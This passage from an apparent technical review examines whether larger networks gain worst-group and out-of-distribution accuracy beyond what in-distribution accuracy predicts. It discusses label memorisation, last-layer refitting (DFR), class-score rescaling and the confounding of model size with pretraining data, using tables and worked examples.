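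Their larger experiment used FMoW-CS, a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region of the world is correlated with the type of building or land use. They fine-tuned over 400 networks and tested them on the original FMoW test set:

- With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, even among networks that had fitted all their training data.
- When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, and the networks fitted every one of them, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.
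- When networks trained on the corrupted labels didn't fit them all, because of early stopping, strong regularization or a narrow design, the trend was positive again but weaker.

The spurious correlation alone therefore wasn't enough to reverse the trend. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that wrong labels weren't enough without the spurious correlation.

A theorem for linear classifiers suggests how memorising mislabelled examples can reduce accuracy under a distribution shift. To memorise such an example, a classifier can put small weights on many nuisance features, which are inputs unrelated to the task. These weights do little harm on ordinary test data, but their effects add up if a shift pushes many nuisance features in the wrong direction together.

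Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size, and the shift pushes against these weights by at least γ on average. Let σ measure the noise in the shift and C be the highest score that the classifier gives to any input in the positive class. If C is at most τγk, the shift reverses the prediction for each such input with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

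In an invented example with τ = M = 0.1, γ = σ = 1 and C = 5, the shift reverses at least 56% of positive predictions when there are 60 nuisance features. With 100 features, it reverses nearly all of them, even though no individual weight has grown.

Sanyal and colleagues warn that scaling up may make the problem worse, but they are referring to training data rather than model size. In their simulations with wrong labels, a larger training set raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, because the share of wrong labels was fixed and a larger set therefore contained more mislabelled examples to memorise.

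The experiment varied model size, using ResNets from 18 to 101 layers, a DenseNet and several widths, but it plotted these models together with variations in learning rate and weight decay. Narrow networks were among those that failed to fit the wrong labels and kept a positive trend. A larger network could therefore lose OOD accuracy just because it is large enough to memorise wrong labels. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, and its label error rate was far higher than we would expect in a carefully labelled benchmark.

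A plot may also fail to show a reversal because its models are too similar. Salaudeen and colleagues cite *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which reports that a more diverse selection of models shows patterns other than a strong positive trend on some real datasets. According to Sanyal and colleagues, the paper also includes a simple linear example in which adding spurious features affects ID and OOD error differently.

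This fits the Gaussian model. Classifiers that all minimise average loss have similar angles for a given core strength, so a plot of them mostly shows differences in core strength. Adding classifiers with other angles makes the trade-off visible. But a more diverse collection isn't the same as a larger network, so we can't infer from an inverse relation of this kind what happens when a single design grows.

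### Test sets in which the cue still works

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that positive trends on popular benchmarks don't show that spurious features do little harm, because misspecified benchmarks have OOD data that lack harmful changes in the cue. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited showed accuracy on the line.

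An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition more simply. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse in the OOD data, or the feature must become much less informative.

These two cases differ greatly in the Gaussian model. Let c = s = 2, and consider only examples in which the cue agrees with the label. If the cue still points the right way in the OOD data but its strength falls from 2 to 1, moving a classifier from 27° to 45° raises ID accuracy from 99.6% to 99.8% and lowers OOD accuracy from 98.7% to 98.3%. This drop is so small that almost any other difference between models would hide it. If the cue reverses instead, OOD accuracy at 45° is 50%.

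Shortcuts that still work OOD are a problem for text as well. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined how well OOD test sets for question answering measure robustness to known shortcuts. The test sets varied greatly, and some did worse than a simple ID test. One reason was that the training and OOD data contained the same shortcuts.

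Waterbirds doesn't have this fault, since its minority groups reverse the cue. Yet WGA on Waterbirds rose steeply with ID accuracy across the backbones tested by Izmailov and colleagues, so reversing the cue isn't enough to remove the positive trend. This is probably because the backbones differ widely in how well they represent birds, and better representations raise accuracy on every group. Whether accuracy on the line appears therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on the dataset.

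This also makes one of the paper's recommendations risky. According to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Stanford HAI's account of the work, researchers should prefer benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line. But a benchmark can lack a trend because its results are noisy or the models tested on it are all equally good, and neither makes it a better test of reliance on spurious features. A sounder way to choose benchmarks is to look for natural interventions. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, which may change a correlation in the real world. Their conditions concern the data, not the size of the network, so they can't be used to predict whether a larger model will lie above a trend.

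### Downward trends inside a pooled test set

Salaudeen and colleagues searched pooled test sets for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. They then used their method, OODSelect, to search for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between probit-transformed ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible.

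Trying every subset is impossible, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step, with a penalty when the subset strays from the chosen size. To avoid a result that holds only for the models used in the search, the researchers measured the final correlation on other models. The table shows the largest subsets they list with a clearly negative correlation (their threshold was −0.3).

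| OOD test set | Examples | Largest subset with a negative trend | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects from four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, animals at camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
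| PACS, drawings of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on a subset containing more than three quarters of the images. This can happen if accuracy changes slowly on the subset and quickly elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that one model scores 2 points lower than another on 77% of the images and 20 points higher on the remaining 23%. Its overall accuracy is then about 3 points higher.

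Several checks suggest that the search didn't find these subsets by chance. Random subsets still showed the strong positive trend. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative trend. The negative trend also persisted, though its strength changed, when the search used some architecture families and the measurement used others.

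It is less clear that spurious features cause the negative trend. OODSelect picks examples because the trend on them is negative, which can happen for other reasons. For example, a better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image and be marked wrong. Label errors could hardly account for three quarters of a test set, but they might explain a subset as small as the one in PACS.

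The X-ray data include some clues, because the selected images differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in how often medical devices were present, and in the frequency of a group of less common conditions of the lung's lining, which rose from 61% to 68%. Salaudeen and colleagues had no such information for most of the other datasets. The published abstract claims only that pooling different kinds of examples can produce the positive trend, while the preprint claimed that it often does.

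A worst group differs from these subsets because researchers define its members by label and spurious feature before seeing any model's results. A negative trend on a selected half of CivilComments therefore doesn't imply that WGA falls as ID accuracy rises. But a labelled group can contain different kinds of examples, and accuracy may rise on some while falling on others.

Salaudeen and colleagues estimated correlations across all their models, which ranged from MobileNets to vision transformers for images and from BERT to GPT-2 for text. They didn't test whether larger models in a family do better or worse on the selected examples than smaller ones with the same ID accuracy.

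## Does the trend hold when only the last layer is refitted?

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) depends on how well a network's backbone represents the core feature and how much weight the last layer gives that feature relative to the spurious one. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits every network's last layer in the same way, so the remaining differences in WGA should come mostly from the backbone's features.

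### Separating the features from their weights

Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, a network processed the bird and the background almost independently. They compared the scores the network gave to a full image, the same bird on plain grey, and the same background without the bird. The score for the full image was close to the sum of the other two. The network added bird and background together in the last layer, where new weights can reduce the background's share.

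ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds with eight different settings had worst-group accuracies ranging from 24.1% to 76.5%, but after DFR refitted the last layer, the range was only 88.0% to 93.1%. So most of the difference in worst-group accuracy between these networks came from the last layer.

The same pattern appears across training methods. Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) with group DRO, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping had a WGA of 90.7%, compared with 68.9% for ERM. After DFR, group DRO had 89.9% and ERM had 91.1%. Of the weight-decay settings tried for a ResNet-50 on CelebA, zero weight decay gave the lowest WGA before DFR and the highest afterwards.

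### How DFR works

1. Train the network with ERM as usual, then discard its last layer.
2. Run the backbone, without changing it, on held-out validation examples and record the features. A ResNet-50 gives 2,048 numbers per image. Rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Build a group-balanced set from all the examples in the smallest group and an equal number, drawn at random, from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
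4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features.
5. Draw ten random balanced sets, fit a regression to each, and average the weights. The averaged weights form the new last layer.

With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and features $z_i$, each regression minimizes

$$\sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

The second term penalizes the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues choose λ by fitting on half of the validation data and measuring WGA on the other half, then refit on balanced sets drawn from all of the validation data. The penalty matters because there are about four times as many features as images. Without it, WGA on Waterbirds after refitting fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging three regressions instead of using one raised WGA on CelebA from about 85% to 88.6%.

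Refitted WGA is the new classifier's worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the usual test set. Refitting often lowers in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On Waterbirds, it raised the WGA of Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered its ID accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

### Refitted WGA across backbones

Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to the same backbones whose ordinary WGA they had plotted. They then plotted WGA after refitting against the original network's ID accuracy.

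| Dataset | Slope after refitting | r² after refitting | Highest refitted WGA reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.9 | 1.0 | 97.2, ConvNeXt-Large |
| CelebA | 4.6 | 1.0 | 92.2, ConvNeXt-Large |
| FMoW | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50.6, ConvNeXt-Small |
| CXR-14 (AUC in place of accuracy) | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the relation is closer to a straight line than it was before refitting, when r² was 0.9 on both. The CelebA backbones with the highest ID accuracy now also have the highest WGA, which was not the case before refitting. An r² that rounds to 1.0 is at least 0.95, so if refitted WGA has a standard deviation of eight points across the backbones, the scatter around the line is at most about 1.8 points. An architecture is therefore unlikely to have features much better than its ID accuracy predicts.

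The slope on Waterbirds fell by more than half, from 8.3 to 3.9. The classifiers trained for ID accuracy in the previous section's Gaussian model behave similarly. Refitting them on balanced groups removes the weight on the spurious feature, and WGA becomes Φ(c), where c is the strength of the core feature.

| Core strength c | ID accuracy of the original classifier (%) | WGA before refitting (%) | WGA after refitting (%) |
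|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 3.8 | 69.1 |
| 1.0 | 94.6 | 28.0 | 84.1 |
| 1.5 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 93.3 |
| 2.0 | 98.9 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
| 2.5 | 99.7 | 97.5 | 99.4 |

From c = 1 to c = 2.5, WGA rises by 13.6 points per point of ID accuracy before refitting and by 3.0 points after it. A clearer core feature makes an ordinary classifier better at recognizing the bird and less reliant on the background, but only the first benefit remains after refitting.

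The model also suggests why refitted WGA should follow ID accuracy. On Waterbirds, the background-only rule reaches 95% accuracy, so a network has to recognise birds to exceed that. Above 95%, ID accuracy partly measures how well the backbone represents the core feature.

FMoW is a less clean test. Its validation images are as recent as its test images, so refitting also adapts the classifier to the change over time. The smallest region has 693 images, so balancing the regions leaves about 56 images for each of the 62 classes. The r² fell slightly, from 0.9 to 0.8, and some of the extra scatter may be error in the new last layer.

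For these three datasets, the plots support the claim that differences between architectures' features largely follow ID accuracy. A larger backbone with better ID accuracy usually has more readable core features too, by about as much as the trend predicts. Izmailov and colleagues found this pattern for both vision transformers and convolutional networks, but they didn't report each backbone's distance from the line or fit separate lines to small and large members of a family, so large networks could still have a small surplus.

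### Why the chest X-rays don't fit

DFR needs examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. CXR-14 has no known healthy patients with a chest drain, so Izmailov and colleagues couldn't build a group-balanced set. They fitted the regression to all the validation data instead and chose the penalty that gave the best result on the worse group of patients.

The aim on this dataset isn't to ignore the drain either, since using it doesn't necessarily worsen predictions for the other patients. Refitting the last layer of the standard DenseNet-121 raised worst-group AUC only from 68.8% to 71.6%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original last layer already weighted the features about correctly.

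If so, the refitted layer mostly adds noise. It is fitted to just 204 sick patients without a drain, while the original layer was trained as part of a network on the full training set. The r² of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence against a trend in the features. But it does show that refitted scores can't be used to measure core features when there is no balanced set, which may often be the case in medicine.

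### The four language models again

Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the two BERT and two DeBERTa models on MultiNLI. Before refitting, BERT-Large was 0.4 points and DeBERTa-Large 2.0 points below a probit line through the two Base models. The last two columns below show the results of the same calculation with their refitted values.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Refitted WGA (%) | Predicted (%) | Distance (points) |
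|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3 | 73.8 | used for the line | – |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9 | 82.3 | used for the line | – |
| BERT-Large | 84.6 | 76.6 | 76.7 | −0.1 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 | +0.7 |

After refitting, both Large models lie almost on the line. DeBERTa-Large's WGA is only 0.8 points above DeBERTa-Base's with the original last layers, but 2.5 points above it with refitted ones. Its features improved about as much as expected from its ID accuracy, but most of that gain didn't show up in WGA with the original last layer. The remaining distance of 0.7 points is about the standard deviation that Kirichenko and colleagues found over five refitted BERT runs on MultiNLI.

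Izmailov and colleagues also used the models' features to predict whether the text contained a negation word, which is the spurious feature. WGA on this task was 80.2% for DeBERTa-Base and 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large, so negation was harder to predict from the larger model's features. ID accuracy doesn't measure this. If the result held for many models, it would be a benefit of size that might not show up in refitted WGA, because refitting already reduces the weight on negation.

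### What refitted WGA leaves out

The refitted classifier uses group labels and extra minority-group images that an ordinary model never had. On Waterbirds, each balanced set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole ImageNet ResNet-50 on only the balanced validation images. It reached a WGA of 89.3%, so a few hundred balanced images can be enough for a high WGA without the Waterbirds training set. When they refitted the last layer on balanced training images instead of held-out ones, WGA on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 80.7%.

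A high refitted WGA also doesn't mean that the original network uses the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a refitted WGA of 89.4% on CelebA, but only 44.0% with its original last layer. The plots therefore can't show that ordinary training makes larger networks rely less on a cue.

High accuracy after refitting also doesn't mean that the network learned the core feature from the task. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1 as the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom halves. Its accuracy was 92.5% for the digits 7 and 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. General-purpose edge and shape detectors can evidently be enough for an easy core feature. A large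 backbone might likewise score well because its features are useful for almost any picture.

Refitting may not remove the spurious feature completely. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the skin data, nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, but no malignant lesion does. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for refitting and testing.

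Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, which Le and colleagues report as the improvement in WGA. But they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before refitting. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, so by the usual definition WGA rose only to 77.7%.

Le and colleagues then made heatmaps of the image regions that activate individual features. DFR had given zero weight to 96% of the features on the skin data and 65% on Waterbirds, including some that responded only to patches. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. Reweighting the features can't separate the lesion from the patch within a single feature. Le and colleagues leave open whether the logistic regression or the backbone is at fault, and they warn that the heatmaps themselves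 may be inaccurate. Larger networks might have fewer of these mixed features, but the study covered only one ResNet-50, so it can't test this.

Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR isn't guaranteed to find the best linear classifier. How far it falls short may differ between backbones. A ResNet-18 has 512 features and a ResNet-50 has 2,048, so DFR has to fit four times as many weights for the larger network from the same 532 images. Refitted WGA for one ResNet-50 also varied by 5.1 points across the eight training settings above, nearly as much as the 6.1-point gap between the standard ResNet-50 and the best ConvNeXt on Waterbirds.

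The choice of refitting data can matter even more. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) refitted the last layer on 32 samples from the original training data. In most cases, including on CelebA, the network already classified all 32 correctly, which limited what refitting could change. In this study, DFR worked best on the medical datasets, with the highest accuracy of all the tested methods on one version of Camelyon17.

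Evidence on training length is mixed. Izmailov and colleagues found that refitted WGA levelled off within five passes through the training data and then stayed roughly constant. *Corner Cases* (2025), which studies how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet-trained networks, found that DFR's accuracy fell with longer fine-tuning while the original model kept improving. If this decline happens at different speeds in small and large networks, training them for the same length could favour one size. These later papers test DFR as a remedy rather than using it to rank many backbones, so they don't repeat the 2022 plots.

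High worst-group accuracy after refitting also leaves little room for a surplus. At a slope of 3.9, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds would rise from 97.2% to 100% after only 0.7 more points of ID accuracy, so the trend has to flatten for better networks. The ceiling also makes differences between backbones look smaller. ConvNeXt-Large led the standard ResNet-50 by 20.0 points before refitting (88.9% against 68.9%) and by 6.1 points afterwards. On the probit scale, its lead shrank only from 0.73 to 0.56, so the larger network kept most of its advantage. Much of the apparent loss comes from measuring the lead in percentage points near 100%.

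### Rescaling the class scores instead

A simpler correction leaves all the weights alone. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply a trained network's score $p_c$ for each class by a factor $s_c$ and predict the class with the highest result:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\ s_c\, p_c$$

A larger factor for "blond" makes the network predict that class more often. Each choice of factors gives one pair of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, and trying hundreds of values traces a curve of the pairs a single network can reach. The factors are chosen on validation data with group labels.

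| Dataset and network | WGA with ERM (%) | WGA after rescaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 34.5 | 82.8 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| CivilComments, DistilBERT | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| FMoW, DenseNet-121 | 34.5 | 35.7 |

On CelebA, rescaling achieved most of DFR's gain in worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by about three points. Most of the low worst-group accuracy seems to come from the network predicting the rare class too rarely, rather than from a large weight on gender.

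Waterbirds is different because its minority groups need opposite corrections. A larger factor for "waterbird" reduces errors on waterbirds on land but causes more errors on landbirds on water. When Seo and Han used separate factors for the two backgrounds, with a second network to predict each image's background, WGA rose to 89.3%. They got the same result without predicting the background when they sorted images into 20 clusters of similar features and chose factors for each cluster.

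To compare whole curves, they define robust coverage. For each of 1,000 minimum levels of average accuracy from 0% upwards, they take the highest WGA that the network can reach while meeting that minimum, and then average the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{d=0}^{999} \max_{s}\left\{\text{WGA}(s) : \text{average accuracy}(s) \ge \frac{d}{1000}\right\}$$

On CelebA, group DRO's coverage was only 4.3 points higher than ERM's (87.3% vs. 83.0%), while its ordinary worst-group accuracy was 53.9 points higher (88.4% vs. 34.5%). Much of group DRO's lead in worst-group accuracy therefore came from its position on the curve.

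Seo and Han used one backbone per dataset in their main experiments, so they compared training methods, not model sizes. Curves like theirs would suit a comparison of sizes well, because an analyst could choose factors that give a small and a large network the same ID accuracy, say 94% on CelebA, and compare their WGAs without fitting a trend line. On Waterbirds, the background would keep its original weight in both networks, so a difference in WGA could still come from either the features or the last layer.

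## Is the gain due to model size or to pretraining data?

If a large backbone has higher worst-group accuracy than a small one at the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy, the reason may be its pretraining data rather than its size. Large backbones are often pretrained on more images, which may include the kinds of birds in Waterbirds.

### Size and data rise together

The AlexNet, VGG, DenseNet and ResNet backbones that Izmailov and colleagues used were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. The backbones pretrained on ImageNet-22k were all ConvNeXts, vision transformers (ViTs) or BEiTs, a related transformer design. The largest networks in the study also came from these families. So the ConvNeXt-Large that did best on Waterbirds differs from a ResNet-50 in size, design and pretraining data. Ghosal and colleagues report that ImageNet-1k has 1.3 million images and that ImageNet-21k, which is nearly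 the same as ImageNet-22k, has 12.8 million.

A simple regression shows what this does to an estimate of the effect of size. Suppose worst-group accuracy (WGA) follows

$$\text{WGA} = a + b\cdot\text{ID} + c\cdot\text{size} + d\cdot\text{data} + \text{noise}$$

where size is 1 for a large network and 0 for a small one, and data is 1 for ImageNet-22k pretraining and 0 for ImageNet-1k. An analyst who leaves out the data term will estimate the effect of size as c + dδ instead of c. Here δ is the share of large networks with ImageNet-22k pretraining minus the share of small ones, among networks with the same ID accuracy.

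Suppose, as an invented example, that size has no effect (c = 0) and the larger dataset adds five points (d = 5). If 80% of the large networks and 20% of the small ones had ImageNet-22k pretraining, the large networks would average three points above the small ones at the same ID accuracy. Adding more networks with the same mix wouldn't shrink this error.

### Backbones that never trained on the benchmark

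Izmailov and colleagues tested how useful a backbone's pretrained features were before fine-tuning. They refit the last layer of downloaded backbones with DFR, without first training the backbones on the benchmark.

| Dataset | Backbone | Refitted WGA without benchmark training (%) | Refitted WGA after it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet-22k | 94.0 | 94.3 |
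| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4 | 76.6 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 |

Fine-tuning on the 4,795 Waterbirds training images barely improved the ConvNeXt. Its lead over the ResNet-50 was 5.8 points before fine-tuning and 1.4 points after. The larger network's advantage therefore came from pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly helped the smaller network.

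Izmailov and colleagues weren't surprised by the ConvNeXt's result because Waterbirds species overlap with ImageNet-22k categories. A network trained to classify those species has been trained directly on the core feature. They conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

Training on the target dataset matters less on CelebA than on the other datasets, where it improved refitted WGA for every backbone tested. Without it, a ConvNeXt-XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 88.3% on CelebA, only about a point below the 89.4% of a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. The best backbone trained on CelebA reached 92.2%.

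Before training on MultiNLI, BERT features were barely better than guessing, which gives 33% because the dataset has three labels. BERT-Large was three points worse than BERT-Base at that stage but 2.8 points better after training. The benefit of a larger BERT therefore appeared during training on MultiNLI, whereas the ConvNeXt already had its lead on Waterbirds before training on that dataset.

Pretraining can also matter at a fixed size. The 94.3% in the table appears to come from a ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k alone. The same architecture reached 97.2% when its pretraining continued on ImageNet-1k. Size can't explain this 2.9-point difference, which is about half of the better version's lead over the standard ResNet-50. But these are single results, and refitted WGA for a ResNet-50 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

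### One network, several kinds of pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues compared five versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in pretraining. One started from random weights, one was pretrained on ImageNet-1k with labels, and three were pretrained on the same images without labels, using DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins. These three methods train a network to give matching outputs for differently altered copies of an image.

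The randomly initialised network did far worse than the others on Waterbirds and FMoW, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA. Pretraining with labels was best overall, though the methods without labels came close.

This complicates the class-overlap explanation, because a network can apparently learn good bird features from ImageNet-1k without any bird labels. But removing the labels leaves the bird pictures in the data, so ImageNet-22k's advantage on Waterbirds could still come from having more bird pictures.

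FMoW's satellite images don't resemble ImageNet photographs, so overlap with the pretraining data should matter less on FMoW. A ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on ImageNet-22k still had a refitted WGA of 50.6%, compared with 41.6% for the standard ResNet-50. Something other than familiar classes must account for most of that gain. It could be another effect of the pretraining, or the two models' different designs and sizes.

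For text, Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base on MultiNLI from three different starting points. We can use their results to check whether pretraining moves a model off the trend. The predictions below use the probit line from our earlier calculation, which passes through the points for the standard BERT-Base and DeBERTa-Base.

| Pretraining of BERT-Base | ID accuracy (%) | WGA (%) | Predicted WGA (%) | Distance (points) |
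|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.1 | 26.0 | 26.5 | −0.5 |
| multilingual Wikipedia | 80.5 | 62.1 | 62.3 | −0.2 |
| English Wikipedia and books | 82.3 | 66.1 | used for the line | – |

In this small set of models, pretraining on English text raised WGA by 40 points, about as much as the rise in ID accuracy predicts. The network without pretraining falls almost exactly on the line that predicts WGA from ID accuracy, even though it is far below the range of the two models that define the line.

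### When pretraining changes the trend

Image models don't always behave this way. Pretraining left the trend unchanged on CIFAR-10 and FMoW but changed it on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that viewpoint explains the difference. ImageNet contains objects photographed from many angles, while each camera trap has a fixed view, so pretraining may teach a network to cope with views that the iWildCam training data lack. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so this ability would add little on FMoW.

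Their theory allows for such a difference. Their proof requires the classifier to be independent of the shift. If the pretraining data contain information about the shift, this no longer holds, and the pretrained models may lie above the line. For Waterbirds, such information would include pictures of the same bird in unusual places. On this account, whether the pretraining images show such cases matters more than how many images there are. This fits the earlier finding that changing the number of CIFAR-10 training images doesn't move models off the line.

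### A surplus that fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues varied both model size and pretraining data in one experiment. They used BiT networks of three sizes, the largest with 152 layers and four times the usual width. Each size had versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded each one's peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test set.

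The peak surplus rose with model size and with larger, more varied pretraining data. Networks that started from random weights had no significant surplus at any point. In a separate test at one model size, pretraining on a larger share of JFT raised the peak until it levelled off. Andreassen and colleagues suspect it levelled off because every network had the same number of pretraining steps, regardless of the amount of data.

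So size and data each contributed to the peak, but that says little about fully fine-tuned networks, whose surplus had faded.

Forgetting how to classify ImageNet doesn't seem to be the main reason effective robustness fades during fine-tuning. When a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness.

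At the peak, the pretrained networks differed from ordinary ones in which images they classified correctly. Every ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images. A BiT network pretrained on JFT and stopped at its peak classified 237 of these images correctly, or about 10%. This contradicts the toy model of Recht and colleagues, in which the same images are hard for every network.

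A surplus on Waterbirds might not fade in the same way. CIFAR-10.1 has no cue whose link to the label reverses, and Ghosal and colleagues saw a ViT's accuracy on minority examples keep rising after its average accuracy had levelled off. So longer fine-tuning may reduce effective robustness on a rebuilt test set but increase it on a worst group.

### Why one ID test set can mislead

Effective robustness is measured relative to in-distribution accuracy, but what counts as in-distribution may differ between models trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how large the resulting error can be.

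Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models, some of which were trained on 15 million captioned images from YFCC, a photo collection. When they plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models. They then built a test set from YFCC and plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against accuracy on that set. In this plot, the ImageNet models lay mostly above the YFCC models.

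Four hypothetical models show why. They all follow the same true relation, in which the logit of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the average of the logits of the two ID accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on YFCC (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong, trained on ImageNet | 75 | 50 | 63.4 |
| weak, trained on ImageNet | 50 | 25 | 36.6 |
| strong, trained on YFCC | 50 | 75 | 63.4 |
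| weak, trained on YFCC | 25 | 50 | 36.6 |

If models are compared only by ImageNet accuracy, the strong YFCC model is matched with the weak ImageNet model, since both score 50%, and it appears to have 26.8 points of effective robustness. The strong ImageNet model also appears to have this surplus when models are compared only by YFCC accuracy. Each model does badly on the other's test set, which makes its OOD accuracy look high by comparison.

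Shi and colleagues therefore replace the line with a plane. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, the predicted OOD accuracy is

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit. Ordinary least squares supplies the two weights and the constant, and effective robustness is again actual minus predicted accuracy. The fit needs models with many combinations of x and y, so they also trained networks on subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of the two.

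The table shows average effective robustness in points. The YFCC and LAION rows are averages over four ImageNet-like OOD test sets. LAION is another collection of captioned images. OpenCLIP is a set of downloaded CLIP models that Shi and colleagues didn't use to fit the plane.

| Models | With one ID test set | With two |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, tested on CIFAR-10.2 | 3.91 | 0.56 |
| CLIP models trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
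| CLIP models trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The plane also fits far better in some cases. On ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings and other renditions, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 for the comparison of ImageNet with LAION. LAION models fine-tuned with WiSE-FT, which averages a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, still had a surplus of 4.68 points, down from 8.29. Shi and colleagues leave open whether this surplus is real robustness, because the training distribution of an averaged network is unclear.

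Extra data can help even when the value on the plane is near zero. The LAION models had higher OOD accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The plane accounts for that advantage through their accuracy on the LAION test set, which reflects their training data. This suits a question about model size, because an advantage that comes from the training images should not be counted as an effect of size.

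The method would be harder to apply to Waterbirds. The pretrained backbones have all been trained on Waterbirds too, so ID accuracy on Waterbirds is a fair first axis. The second axis would be accuracy on images like those used for pretraining, but ImageNet-21k has no available test set, according to *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), which examines harmful cues in ImageNet. Placing models on the plane also requires full knowledge of their training data, which companies often keep private.

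### Varying size and data separately

The cleanest way to separate the two factors is to pretrain several sizes of one architecture on each of several datasets, fine-tune all the models in the same way, and compare their distances from a single trend of worst-group accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. This design measures the effect of each factor with the other held fixed. It also shows whether size helps more when there is more data.

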